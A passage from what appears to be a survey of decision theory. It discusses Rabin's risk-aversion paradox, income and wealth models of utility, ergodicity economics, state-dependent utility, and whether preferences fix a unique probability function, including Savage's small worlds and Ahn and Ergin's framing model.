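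A simple utility function, like one of Wakker's examples, produces this pattern. Let a gain of *x* dollars have a utility of *x* and a loss of *x* dollars −2*x*. At any level of wealth, the small bet has an expected utility of 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 20 = −4.5, so the agent rejects it. But it accepts an even chance of losing $100 or gaining anything over $200. If it measures gains and losses from zero instead, $990, $1,000 and $1,011 are all gains, and it takes the small bet.

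This agent's utility function is the same at every level of wealth if outcomes are changes in wealth, but it depends on the agent's starting wealth if outcomes are total wealth. When the agent starts with $1,000, the utility of having $1,000 lies 20/31, or about 0.65, of the way from the utility of having $990 to the utility of having $1,011. When it starts with nothing, the figure is 10/21, or about 0.48. Because these fractions differ, no change of zero point and unit can turn one set of utilities into the other.

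Cox and Sadiraj (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, defend such functions by distinguishing the theory from its models. They count as expected utility theory any theory whose axioms make the value of a lottery linear in its probabilities, and they describe three models that qualify:

- In the *terminal wealth* model, utility depends on the sum of initial wealth and income, *u*(*w* + *y*).
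- In the *income* model, it depends on income alone, *v*(*y*).
- In the *income and initial wealth* model, it depends on both but not necessarily on their sum, *u*(*w*, *y*).

Rabin's theorem applies only to the terminal wealth model. Most theories of bidding in auctions already use the income model, but Cox and Sadiraj admit it has the odd implication that someone who came into a fortune would put exactly as much money into a risky asset as before. They therefore developed the model in which utility depends on both wealth and income. It lets attitudes to risk vary with wealth without treating a dollar won and a dollar already owned as interchangeable.

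This model can use a single utility function only because each outcome includes the agent's starting wealth. This is like treating "five tokens when the states are equally likely" as a separate outcome. Without some restriction on *u*(*w*, *y*), the agent's attitude to gains and losses could be entirely different at a starting wealth of $1,000 and at $1,001.

Lewandowski (2014), in *Buying and selling price for risky lotteries and expected utility theory*, proposes a model in which people set aside part of their wealth for gambling and apply an ordinary utility function to that part alone. With logarithmic utility, an agent turns down the small bet only if it has set aside less than $110. An agent that always sets aside $105 will therefore turn it down however rich it is, but will still accept an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $64,000.

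Lewandowski uses the same idea to explain why people ask more for a lottery ticket than they would pay for it. An agent with logarithmic utility and $50 of gambling wealth will pay at most about $29 for a ticket with an even chance of winning $100. If it already owns the ticket as well as the $50, it won't sell the ticket for less than about $37. With $100,000 of gambling wealth, both prices are within two cents of $50.

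### Is utility of income still expected utility?

Wakker agrees that people often evaluate changes in wealth, but denies that a theory based on such changes is expected utility theory. In the classical theory an agent's initial wealth is constant, so each change corresponds to exactly one total. If the agent starts with $1,000, we can write "+$11" for "having $1,011". In the income model the point of comparison changes from one choice to another, so the same total may count as a gain in one choice and a loss in another. Wakker identifies this with *reference dependence*, which is part of prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's rival to expected utility theory.

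He shows that a basic theorem fails as a result. In the classical theory, an agent is averse to risk exactly when its utility function is concave. With a moving reference point, an agent can be averse to risk even if its utility function is convex over gains and over losses. This happens if each dollar lost always matters more than each dollar gained and the agent compares every gamble with the sure sum on offer.

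Wakker also objects that reference dependence is irrational, since having $5 in your pocket and $15 in your hand is no different from having $10 in each. A mathematician might study a utility function that treats them differently, but Wakker uses the name "expected utility" for a standard of rationality that such a function does not meet. He thinks rational people should be nearly indifferent to risk when moderate sums are at stake. Utility is then close to linear over those sums, so it makes little difference whether we apply it to total wealth or to changes in wealth. On this view, the right response to Rabin's theorem is to take the small bet.

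Part of this dispute is about a name. Rubinstein has the better case on the axioms, which don't mention wealth and which an agent who ranks changes in wealth need not violate. But that doesn't answer Wakker's complaint about rationality, which depends on whether a $10 loss that leaves you with $990 is a different outcome from a $990 gift. By Broome's principle, they are different only if it is rational to mind losing as such. If it isn't, the agent has ranked the same gambles in two ways. Wakker's complaint therefore requires that minding losses as such be irrational, at least for adults with bank accounts and sums this small. That claim is about what is worth caring about and does not follow from the axioms.

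### Rubinstein's two-stage case

Rubinstein himself points out another problem with separate rankings. It arises for the agent who turns down the small bet at a wealth of $1,000 but, with nothing, prefers an even chance of $990 or $1,011 to a certain $1,000. Suppose this agent starts with nothing and receives the gamble in two stages. It first gets $1,000. It then faces the small bet, but has a last chance to decline it and keep the $1,000.

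The ranking at a wealth of zero favours keeping the bet, while the ranking at $1,000 favours giving it up. Both describe the agent correctly, so to predict its choice at the second stage we need a further assumption about how it settles the conflict. If the later ranking prevails, the agent ends up with the certain $1,000 that it had ranked below the gamble. An agent that foresees this might pay at the start to remove the last chance to give up the bet. If the earlier ranking prevails, the agent keeps a bet that it would refuse if someone offered it separately.

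An agent that satisfies the final-wealth assumption has no such conflict, because it compares the same totals at both stages. Stable utilities for final wealth therefore prevent some conflicts that the axioms allow when applied separately at each wealth level. Rubinstein warns that anyone who gives them up will face many inconsistent plans and money pumps.

He still doesn't conclude that Rabin has refuted expected utility, because a parallel argument makes an ordinary theory of patience look equally absurd. In that argument, Adam has a single ranking of schedules for eating apples, and he likes up to two a day. On any day without an apple, he would give up two of tomorrow's apples to have one now, and on any day with one apple, he would give up one of tomorrow's to have a second.

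Suppose Adam is due to get nothing today and one apple on each of the next two days. He would rather get both apples tomorrow, and would like a single apple today even better. He therefore prefers one apple today to one on each of the next two days. By repeating the argument, Rubinstein shows that Adam also prefers one apple today to an apple a day for four days after a delay of two days, or for eight days after a delay of three. With a delay of 17 days, the daily apples would last more than 120 years, so Adam would give up an apple a day for the rest of his life, starting on day 18, for one apple today.

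In both arguments, a preference that seems harmless on any one occasion leads to absurd results when a single ranking must include it at every point. Rubinstein doubts that any set of assumptions is safe from such results when applied far from the cases that inspired it. That is a fair warning about models of behaviour, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to know how to choose and still has to decide whether to take the bet.

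### Experiments on gains, losses and wealth

Bleichrodt and colleagues tested which departure from the classical theory explains why people commonly refuse Rabin's small bet. They gave 77 students in Rotterdam five versions of it. In two versions, they adjusted the probability of winning to offset any tendency to overweight or underweight probabilities, which they had measured for each student. The last two versions used the same probability as the second adjusted version.

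| Offer | Percentage choosing the safe option |
|---|---|
| Even chance of gaining €11 or losing €10 | 88 |
| Same prizes, corrected for one set of weights on probabilities (average chance of winning 0.63) | 74 |
| Same prizes, corrected for separate weights on gains and losses (average chance of winning 0.52) | 87 |
| €11 in advance, then a choice between no change and a gamble on gaining €11 or losing €10 | 78 |
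| €1 in advance, then a choice between €10 and a gamble on €21 or nothing | 62 |

The last two offers lead to the same totals, either €11 for certain or a gamble that leaves the student with €22 or €1. Any utility function of final wealth must therefore treat them alike. But the share of students who chose the certain €11 was 16 percentage points lower when the offer contained no losses, a difference that would arise by chance about 4 times in 100. The students' utilities for gains were close to linear, and losses weighed about twice as much as gains. Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that loss aversion is the only cause of Rabin's paradox.

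Bleichrodt and colleagues have direct evidence for reference dependence, since each student faced both offers. Justifying the word "only" takes stronger evidence. When they had nothing to lose, 62 per cent of the students still played safe, but in a sample of 77 that is not clearly different from half. The two offers also differ by a starting sum of only €10. To extend the result to large differences in wealth, Bleichrodt and colleagues reason that people at very different levels of wealth turn down the small bet, so any one of them would probably still do so if richer.

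An earlier experiment by James Cox and colleagues, which Bleichrodt and colleagues discuss, used much larger sums. The researchers offered 41 German students a choice between a certain amount and an even chance of ending up with €100 less or €110 more. The certain amounts ranged from €3,000 to €110,000, and a casino arrangement gave the students a small chance of playing for real money. Most preferred the certain amount at all six levels.

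This result is also a problem for the income model. All the sums were prizes, so the model has to attribute the caution at each level to utility of income. If the same caution holds at the levels in between, Rabin's derivation applies to *v*(*y*) just as it did to *u*(*w*). The result also counts against Rubinstein's guess that people ignore small differences between large, similar prizes. Unequal weights on equally likely outcomes could explain the caution. Someone with linear utility will make these choices if they give the better outcome of an even gamble a weight of 10/21 or less instead of 1/2.

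Andersen and colleagues looked instead at what people own outside the laboratory. In 2015 they asked 442 adults in Greater Copenhagen to make 60 choices each between lotteries with prizes of up to 6,750 kroner, or about $1,000. Official Danish records supplied each person's net wealth, including property, shares, pensions and debts. Average wealth was about 3.07 million kroner. The model combines wealth *w* with a prize *y* in the following way and then applies a utility function to the result:

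$$v(w,y)=\left(\omega\,w^{\rho}+y^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

If *ω* and *ρ* are both 1, people add the prize to their wealth, as the final-wealth assumption requires. If *ω* is 0, they ignore their wealth. The estimate of *ω* for the whole sample was 0.00000625, so the average person behaved as though they added about 19 kroner of wealth to the prizes. When Andersen and colleagues fitted the model to each person separately, 77 per cent behaved as if they added less than 10 kroner, and nobody behaved as if they added all their wealth.

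In part of the same study, 220 of the subjects chose between sums such as 2,700 kroner for certain and a gamble that paid either 2,540 or 2,880. The subjects did not become significantly less cautious when the experimenters raised all three sums together, at least over the range they could afford to test.

The estimate for the whole sample comes from comparing rich people with poor people, on the assumption that they have the same tastes. If wealthier Danes are more cautious by temperament, the estimate will understate how far people take their wealth into account. Bleichrodt and colleagues object that the study can't distinguish people who ignore their wealth from people who have a particular kind of utility function for final wealth. With *u*(*w* + *y*) = −*e*<sup>−*a*(*w* + *y*)</sup>, for example, a change in wealth changes only the unit of utility and so never alters a choice.

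This objection is correct, but it brings back Rabin's problem. An agent with this utility function who turns down an even chance of losing 160 kroner or gaining 180 will also turn down an even chance of losing 1,000 kroner (about $150) or gaining any sum at all. A single utility function of final wealth can explain such refusals only if the Danes are that cautious. Laura Schechter's study of farmers in Paraguay, *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2006), combined choices among moderate risks with survey data on income. Bleichrodt and colleagues read her findings as support for the view that people evaluate changes in wealth rather than total wealth, which agrees with the Danish study.

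### Ergodicity economics

A research programme called *ergodicity economics* makes utility depend on how wealth grows. The physicist Ole Peters, its best-known advocate, set out the case in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019). Suppose a coin toss raises your wealth by 50 per cent on heads and lowers it by 40 per cent on tails. On average, each toss adds 5 per cent. But if you keep playing with everything you own, heads and tails will come up about equally often, and one of each multiplies your wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. In the long run, you are almost certain to lose nearly all of it. If the coin instead added 50 kroner or took away 40, you would gain about 5 kroner per toss over repeated play.

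Peters recommends choosing whatever makes wealth grow fastest over time. This amounts to maximising expected utility with a linear utility function when gains and losses are additive, and with a logarithmic one when they are multiplicative. The advice therefore requires an agent to change its utility function whenever the way its wealth grows changes.

In *Ergodicity-Breaking Reveals Time Optimal Decision Making in Humans* (2021), David Meder and colleagues tested whether people do this. On each of two days, 18 subjects learned what a set of images meant and then chose repeatedly between gambles on them. On one day, each image stood for an amount of money that the subject would gain or lose. On the other, each stood for a factor by which the subject's money would be multiplied. The subjects were more averse to risk on the day when gains and losses multiplied, and the utility functions that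 best fitted their choices were close to those that Peters's theory recommends.

Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang replied to Peters, and to an early version of the experiment, in *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem* (2020). They argue that expected utility theory makes no assumption about long-run averages, because it is a theory of single choices. They also deny that long-run growth is all that people should care about. In one of their examples, the choice is between a large certain loss and an almost certain gain with a negligible risk of an even larger loss. For instance, you might have to choose between losing 99 per cent of your wealth for certain and taking a gamble that doubles it but has a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything. Because repeating the gamble would eventually leave you with nothing, the rule of fastest growth favours the certain loss, which is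 terrible advice for a choice you make only once.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang object that the two days of the experiment differed in more than how wealth grew. Multiplying is harder than adding, and the subjects may have been less sure what they stood to win. They also object that the analysis treats each choice in isolation. The choices formed a sequence, so an expected-utility maximiser would have looked ahead to the final amount.

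Looking ahead can make a fixed utility function seem to change. For example, an agent might have 1,000 kroner and logarithmic utility for the amount it finally takes home. It is offered an even chance of losing 400 kroner or gaining 500. If later rounds will multiply whatever it has by a fixed factor, it declines, because 600 × 1,500 is less than 1,000 × 1,000 and the factor doesn't affect the comparison. If later rounds will instead add a guaranteed 4,000 kroner, it accepts, because 4,600 × 5,500 is more than 5,000 × 5,000. An observer who considered only the 1,000 kroner in hand would infer a different utility function for each kind of growth. How much of the Copenhagen result this explains depends on what the subjects expected from later rounds.

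## Whether preferences determine a single probability function

In most of the experiments so far, the subjects knew the probabilities, so economists could attribute to utility whatever the probabilities didn't explain. Usually nobody supplies the probabilities, and we have to infer both them and the utilities from preferences. Savage's theorem lets us do this only if we assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state, and we can't tell from a preference ranking which outcomes meet that condition.

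### Dollars or euros

In *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane used currencies to illustrate the problem. In a simple version with two states, one euro is worth $1 in state A and $2 in state B. An agent values each extra dollar as much as the last, and is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 in A and one that pays $1 in B.

Savage infers an agent's credences from bets with the same prize. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the agent is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 in A and one that pays $1 in B. Each state then has a probability of 1/2. But we could just as well use a prize of €1. If €1 is worth $1 in A and $2 in B, the agent finds a €1 ticket on B twice as good as one on A. By the same method, A then has a probability of 1/3 and B has a probability of 2/3.

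Both pairs of probabilities fit everything the agent chooses, as the following two bets illustrate.

| Bet | Expected dollars, at 1/2 and 1/2 | Expected euros, at 1/3 and 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| $6 (€6) in A, $2 (€1) in B | 4 | 2.67 |
| $3 (€3) in A, $3 (€1.50) in B | 3 | 2 |

For every bet, the expected number of euros is two thirds of the expected number of dollars, so the same bet always has the higher expectation in both calculations.

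These choices might come from an American who spends only dollars and thinks A and B equally likely, or from a German who spends only euros and thinks B twice as likely as A. Watching them learn wouldn't help us tell them apart. If both conditionalize on evidence that is three times as probable in A as in B, the American's credence in A rises to 3/4 and the German's to 3/5, but each now values $1 paid in A three times as much as $1 paid in B.

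Listing both dollars and euros as outcomes doesn't remove the need to choose a currency. The agent prefers $1.50 to €1 in state A, and €1 to $1.50 in state B. Savage's postulate P3 rules this out, because it requires the agent to rank outcomes the same way in both states. We therefore have to decide which prizes count as constant before the theorem yields any probabilities.

### Trading probability against utility

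*Realism and representations in decision theory* gives a general form of this result. Take an agent with credences *p* and utilities *u*, and let *q* be any other probability function that gives zero probability to exactly the same states. We can describe the agent as having the credences *q* if we adjust the utility of each outcome *x* in each state *s*:

$$v(x,s)=\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(x),\qquad\text{so that}\qquad q(s)\,v(x,s)=p(s)\,u(x)$$

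The expected utility of every act stays the same. For example, suppose we change the walker's credence in rain from 0.6 to 0.3, double the utilities in rain and multiply the utilities in dry weather by 4/7. Taking the umbrella is still worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20/7 = 5, and leaving it is still worth 0.7 × 40/7 = 4. On this description, the walker thinks rain is unlikely but cares three and a half times as much about what happens in rain as about what happens in dry weather.

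A utility function like *v*, in which the value of an outcome depends on the state, is *state-dependent*. Such functions are often sensible. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs*, notes that insurance economists commonly let a person's utility depend on their health.

We can even give a steady credence of 0.5 to the agent who used 0.6 for rain when the prize was $100 and 0.4 when it was $50, provided that $100 is worth 20 per cent more than its average value in rain and 20 per cent less in dry weather, and the reverse is true of $50. The agent's choices still violate Savage's postulate P4, which requires the preferred bet not to depend on the size of the prize, but we can't tell from them whether the agent has unsteady credences or strange tastes in money.

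### Mr. Smith's bets

Savage's postulates exclude some kinds of state-dependent utility but not others. Robert Aumann raised the issue in a letter to Savage about a man whose wife is gravely ill. In Baccelli's version, Mrs. Smith faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Her husband is a surgeon, and a decision theorist offers him bets on the result to try to find out how likely he thinks she is to survive.

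If she lives, a prize of *x* has a utility of *x* for Mr. Smith. Baccelli considers four ways in which her death might change this.

| Utility of *x* if she dies | His credence in success | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|
| √*x* (he becomes cautious) | 1/2 | The answer depends on the prize |
| −*x* (he becomes an ascetic) | 2/3 | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| constant (nothing matters to him) | 1/2 | Success is certain |
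| *x*/2 (he enjoys everything less) | 1/2 | Success has a probability of 2/3 |

The cautious husband violates P4. With a prize of 100, he would rather bet on an event with probability 0.1 in which his wife lives than on her death, because 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × √100. With a prize of 9, he would rather bet on her death, because 0.5 × √9 is more than 0.1 × 9. The ascetic violates P3, since he prefers more money if she lives and less if she dies.

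A husband who stops caring about money, or who enjoys it half as much, satisfies all of Savage's postulates, yet the decision theorist gets his credences wrong. P3 and P4 ensure that some utility function with the same values in every state fits his preferences, but not that it is his actual utility function. Baccelli concludes that unless we assume it is, the theorem constrains the probabilities very little. Any probability function will do if it gives positive probability to every event that makes a difference to the agent's preferences.

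Baccelli argues that the usual defence of simplifying assumptions in economics does not apply to constant utilities. That defence is for assumptions that are only roughly true of behaviour. Here the preferences are exactly the same whether or not the utilities are constant, so the assumption goes beyond anything an observer could measure.

Baccelli instead appeals to a theorem by Karni and Schmeidler that uses preferences about hypothetical situations. Suppose we ask the American and the German to imagine that a fair coin will decide the exchange rate. The American is still indifferent between $1 in A and $1 in B. The German now prefers $1 in A, where it is worth a whole euro. From their answers we can work out how much each values the prizes in each state, and we can then infer their credences from their real bets.

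The method works only if people can answer such questions reliably. Nobody can offer Mr. Smith a choice in which a coin decides whether his wife survives, so his answer expresses a preference he could never act on. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must go beyond actual choices in some way like this.

### Jeffrey and Bolker's looser result

In Jeffrey's theory, the agent ranks propositions such as "it rains", so there are no constant prizes. Bolker's theorem for the theory allows several probability functions to fit one ranking, even if the agent always follows Jeffrey's own rule. Suppose exactly one of three kinds of weather will occur. Both of the following descriptions then fit the same preferences.

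| | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |
| Cloud | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sunshine | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Combinations of the three also have the same ranking on both descriptions. "Cloud or sunshine" has a desirability of 1 on the original description and 2/3 on the new one, so it falls between cloud and sunshine on both. "Rain or sunshine" has a desirability of 0 on both, the same as cloud.

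To construct such examples, choose the zero point so that a proposition certain to be true has a desirability of 0. If *P* and *V* are the original probabilities and desirabilities, and *k* is a number, the new ones are

$$P'(X)=P(X)\,[1+kV(X)],\qquad V'(X)=\frac{V(X)}{1+kV(X)}$$

In the table, *k* is 1/2. Other values work too, provided that 1 + *kV*(*X*) is positive for every proposition the agent ranks. If the desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, only *k* = 0 meets this condition, so the probability function is unique.

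The agent thinks rain is twice as likely as sunshine on the original description, but half as likely on the new one. This kind of reversal is unavoidable in Bolker's setting. The notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cite a result by C. Villegas which implies that two different probability functions on such a domain must order some propositions differently by likelihood. So if a preference ranking fits more than one probability function, it doesn't settle every comparison of likelihood.

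Elliott (2017) observes in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction* that one might treat two functions as expressing the same credences if they put propositions in the same order. That reply doesn't work for the weather example. James Joyce instead starts with two rankings, one of preference and one of likelihood. Together they can determine a single probability function, but then we no longer derive the agent's credences from preferences alone.

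### Zynda's other belief functions

So far we have assumed that the agent maximises expected utility or expected desirability. As Elliott emphasises, a uniqueness result always depends on which decision rule we assume. In *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000), Zynda considered what happens when we change the rule as well as the credences.

In his example, we replace every probability *p* with *b* = 9*p* + 1, so that degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. The walker's 0.6 for rain becomes 6.4, and the 0.4 for no rain becomes 4.6. These numbers break the laws of probability because they add up to 11, while certainty is 10. But suppose the walker also uses a different rule, multiplying the degree of belief in each state by the utility, subtracting the utility, and adding up the results. Taking the umbrella then scores (6.4 × 5 − 5) + (4.6 × 5 − 5) = 45, and leaving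 it behind scores 0 + (4.6 × 10 − 10) = 36. Each score is nine times the act's expected utility, as it would be for any other act.

The philosopher Alan Hájek replied that *probabilism*, the view that rational credences obey the laws of probability, concerns functions that satisfy the standard axioms, and Zynda's function does not satisfy them. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that this reply is unconvincing because a credence is a state of a person, not a number, and the same state might have several numerical descriptions. Zynda's scale could then be another way of writing down the walker's ordinary credences, much as the same temperature can be written in Fahrenheit or Celsius.

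Other alternatives are harder to dismiss as a change of scale. Suppose we square each of the walker's probabilities, which gives 0.36 for rain and 0.16 for no rain, and use rank-dependent utility with the better outcome weighted by the square root of its credence. The better outcome of leaving the umbrella has a credence of 0.16, so its weight is 0.4 and the act is worth 4, as before. But this walker is less confident than the original one and has an attitude to risk that offsets the lower confidence.

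*Realism and representations in decision theory* defends a kind of mentalism on which Zynda's description is equivalent to the standard one, but the rank-dependent and state-dependent descriptions are rivals to it. A constructivist would count them all as equivalent because they fit the same preferences.

Zynda suggested that the only real facts about an agent's beliefs are those shared by all the descriptions that fit, such as that the agent considers rain more likely than snow. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, object that we also need facts about how much more likely the agent considers one thing than another. Hardly anyone would need to think before choosing whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. Choosing between Bush and Dick Cheney being an alien would take a little longer, and the natural explanation is that people consider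 those two propositions closer in probability.

Zynda could reply that a large enough set of comparisons contains some of this information. Comparing rain with sequences of coin tosses, as in Savage's derivation, is enough to distinguish a credence of 0.6 from one of 0.5. But this requires a stable ranking of events by likelihood, and we may not be able to derive one if utilities are state-dependent.

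### Meacham and Weisberg against reading beliefs off preferences

Suppose Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility and his preferences satisfy every axiom. If his credences and utilities were replaced with Moriarty's but his preferences stayed the same, he would no longer maximise expected utility relative to the credences and utilities he then had. The representation theorem would still give the same result, because it depends only on his preferences. Meacham and Weisberg conclude that the theorem describes a possible expected-utility maximiser with Holmes's preferences, whose credences and utilities may differ from Holmes's.

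To connect the two, we also need to claim that the probabilities and utilities in the theorem are the agent's real ones. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this claim is either unsupported or uninteresting. As a claim about psychology, it must account for people who reliably violate the axioms. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not on a $2,295 computer. If we restrict the claim to people whose preferences satisfy all the axioms, we have no evidence for it, because we have never met anyone like that.

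If we instead define credences and utilities as whatever the theorem assigns, most people have neither. Those who do have them maximise expected utility by definition, so it is pointless to tell them they ought to.

The notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry suggest that if someone's preferences fit the expected-utility formula, the best explanation may be that they have the corresponding beliefs and desires. This reply works well against Zynda's 9*p* + 1, because its rule includes a subtraction that only undoes the shift in the scale. It also makes the case of Holmes with Moriarty's beliefs look like an extraordinary coincidence. But it doesn't help with the American and the German, because their explanations are equally simple.

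David Christensen tried to connect preferences to credences with a norm instead of a definition. If you think one event more likely than another, you ought to prefer staking a desirable prize on it. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this norm constrains only the order of your credences. Someone who replaces each probability *p* below 1 with 1/(1 − *p*) − 2 still obeys it, even though a credence of 0.4 becomes −1/3. The norm also assumes that we know when two bets offer the same prize. The American and the German would both obey it, one for dollars and the other for euros.

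Constructivists can accept that credence is partly a technical term and say that it replaces a vague everyday notion with a precise one, as scientific definitions often do. Meacham and Weisberg reply that a good replacement should apply to most of the same people as the original. Elliott has since shown how to weaken this objection in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*. His axioms cover only some of an agent's preferences, and they allow the agent to have incoherent credences and to maximise expected utility only for a limited class of gambles.

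But Elliott doesn't think preferences settle everything about credences. Credences also respond to evidence and reasoning, which a description based only on preferences leaves out. If Mr. Smith has seen half of all such operations succeed and knows nothing special about his wife's case, that is a good reason to interpret his bets using a credence of 1/2 instead of 2/3. This seems the most promising way to keep preferences central, but it gives up strict constructivism.

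### Whether credences or utilities have changed

These results limit what an observer can learn about stability from preferences. Suppose that on Monday Mr. Smith values a prize he would get if his wife survives twice as much as the same prize if she dies. On Tuesday he values the two equally. He may have expected all along to enjoy money half as much without her, and lowered his credence in her survival from 1/2 to 1/3. Or his credence may have stayed at 1/2, while he came to think he would enjoy money as much without her as with her.

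Probabilities and utilities can also change while preferences stay the same. Suppose that between Monday and Tuesday Mr. Smith's credence in her survival instead rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and he also comes to think that her death wouldn't affect his enjoyment of money. He still finds the prize that depends on her survival twice as good as the one that depends on her death, so he would make the same bets as before.

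Some changes in utility show up in an expected utility maximiser's preferences. To offset a change in a state's probability, we multiply all the utilities in that state by the same number, which preserves their relative spacing. If a walker's utilities for being wet, encumbered and free in the rain go from 0, 5 and 10 to 2, 4 and 8, no change of credence can account for the difference. We still couldn't infer that the walker's credence in rain had stayed the same, because the value of all three outcomes in the rain might have changed as well.

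A mentalist can look for other evidence, such as what Mr. Smith has read about the operation. A strict constructivist has to choose by convention which prizes are constant, and the choice can affect whether an agent's credences count as stable. Suppose news arrives on Tuesday that the euro will be worth $3 in state B instead of $2, while the agent still finds $1 in A exactly as good as $1 in B. The agent's credence in B has stayed at 1/2 if dollars are the constant prizes, but has risen from 2/3 to 3/4 if euros are.

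## Whether an event keeps its probability when the problem is described differently

Savage knew of a problem similar to the one with dollars and euros, in which a person gets two sets of probabilities by describing a decision in more or less detail. He distinguished the *grand world*, whose states specify everything that could matter to the person, from the *small worlds* in which people make decisions. Each state of a small world combines many states of the grand world, just as "the brown egg is rotten" covered 2,048 states of the dozen eggs. A small world's outcomes also leave out detail. "A weekend at the coast" may turn out well or badly, so in the grand world it is an act whose value depends on the state.

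### When a small world gives different probabilities

Suppose someone can win a weekend at the coast, which is worth 10 if the sun shines and 0 if it rains. Staying at home is also worth 0. The air pressure on Friday is equally likely to be high or low. If the pressure is high, the probability of sun is 0.9 and the weekend's expected value is 9. If the pressure is low, the probability is 0.3 and the expected value is 3.

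This person now uses a small world in which the only states are high and low pressure and the only outcomes are "weekend" and "no weekend". A ticket that wins the weekend if the pressure is high is worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, and a ticket that wins it if the pressure is low is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The first ticket is worth three times as much as the second, so if "weekend" is a single outcome with a single utility, high pressure must have a probability of 3/4, even though the person thinks high and low pressure are equally likely.

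These preferences break none of Savage's postulates, provided that we add enough coin tosses to divide the states finely. The weekend is better than no weekend in both states, as P3 requires, and P4 has no second prize to compare. In general, if *P* is the grand-world probability and *d* is how much better one small-world outcome is than another, the small-world probability of a state *B* is

$$Q(B)=P(B)\,\frac{E[d\mid B]}{E[d]}$$

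Here that is 0.5 × 9/6 = 0.75. The two probabilities agree only if, for every pair of outcomes, *d* has the same expected value in every small-world state. If sunshine had a probability of 0.6 whatever the pressure, the weekend would be worth 6 in both states and *Q* would equal *P*.

Savage called a small world a *pseudo-microcosm* if the person's preferences in it satisfy the postulates, and a real *microcosm* if its probabilities also match those of the grand world. He thought it unlikely that anyone would mistake one for the other, but admitted he could not find a practical test to tell them apart.

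The 3/4 does no harm as long as the person uses it only for bets on weekends, because those bets rank the same in the small world as in the grand world. But someone who also uses 3/4 as the probability of high pressure in a bet for money will pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the pressure is high. That ticket is worth only 50 cents if a dollar has the same value in either state. So using the same number in both problems is a mistake if the number partly measures the value of a prize.

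We can't check for this by comparing each small world with the grand world, because nobody has a full description of the grand world. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), James Joyce treats an evaluation in a small world as the agent's best estimate of the grand-world evaluation. On this view, an agent who decides in a small world is committed to thinking that a fuller description would not change the decision, and should add more detail if it doubts this.

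Shafer regards small worlds, probabilities and preferences as things people construct when they analyse a problem. On his view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy that compares the problem with a gambler's in a pure game of chance. Such an argument may be good or bad, and the analogy is poor for the weekend at the coast because a gambler's prize is worth the same whichever number comes up.

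Savage's proof needs a collection of events that includes infinite combinations of its members, but Gaifman and Liu's proof needs only finite combinations. An agent can therefore have exact probabilities in a small world with a few everyday states and a supply of coin tosses, without needing a grand world. This does not ensure that the probabilities in one small world agree with those in another.

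A stricter response is to limit the theory to simple situations. Savage compared planning everything in advance to the proverb "look before you leap", and deciding as you go to "cross that bridge when you come to it". *Making decisions in large worlds* calls a world small if it is always feasible to look before you leap, and argues that Bayesian decision theory does not solve the general problem of rational choice. Binmore (2017) complains that modern Bayesians treat Savage's theory as the rational way to choose in all circumstances, although Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply it beyond small worlds.

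### A weight for every event on the list

In the weekend example, the agent had consistent probabilities for the grand world. Ahn and Ergin's *Framing Contingencies* (2007) models an agent whose probabilities depend on the description itself. Its opening example compares two health insurance contracts. One has a $500 deductible for surgery. The other lists a $500 deductible for laminotomy, an operation on the spine, and a $500 deductible for all other surgeries. Both give the same cover, but a consumer might pay more for the second because it reminds her of an operation she had overlooked.

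In the model, a description is a partition of the states, meaning a list of events of which exactly one will occur. The agent has a separate preference ranking for each partition. When she compares two contracts with different lists, she reads both, so she uses the ranking for the coarsest partition that separates every event on either list.

The agent also has a weight *ν*(*E*) for each event. To find the probability of an event on a list *π*, we divide its weight by the total weight of the events on that list:

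$$\mu_\pi(E)=\frac{\nu(E)}{\sum_{F\in\pi}\nu(F)}$$

She then maximises expected utility with these probabilities. The weights need not be additive, so the weight of "fire or theft" may differ from the sum of the weights of fire and theft. For example, a householder might give fire a weight of 2, theft 1, "fire or theft" 2, and neither 3, ignoring the possibility of both. The last column shows the most she would pay for a policy that pays $1,000 if there is damage, assuming her utility is linear in money.

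| Events on the list | Weights | Probability of damage | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire or theft; neither | 2, 3 | 2/5 | $400 |
| Fire; theft; neither | 2, 1, 3 | 3/6 | $500 |

She will refuse the policy at $450 if the insurer describes the risk as one event, but buy it at that price if the insurer lists fire and theft separately. Listing them separately also lowers her probability that neither happens from 3/5 to 1/2, although the description of that outcome has not changed.

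The householder gives "fire or theft" the same weight as fire alone, as if she forgets about theft unless someone mentions it. Ahn and Ergin call an event *completely unforeseen* if it never adds weight to a larger event but gets some weight when listed by itself. An event is *foreseen* if mentioning it never changes her choices. If every possible event on a list gets some weight, the weights of foreseen events add up in the ordinary way, so she behaves like Savage's agent on those events.

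In an extreme case, an agent gives every event the same weight. Ahn and Ergin use this case to explain a mistake by the mathematician Jean d'Alembert, who put the probability of at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin at 2/3 instead of 3/4. He listed three possibilities (heads on the first toss, tails then heads, and two tails) and treated them as equally likely. If someone had offered him a bet on heads followed by tails, he would have had to split his first possibility in two, and equal weights would then have given him the right answer.

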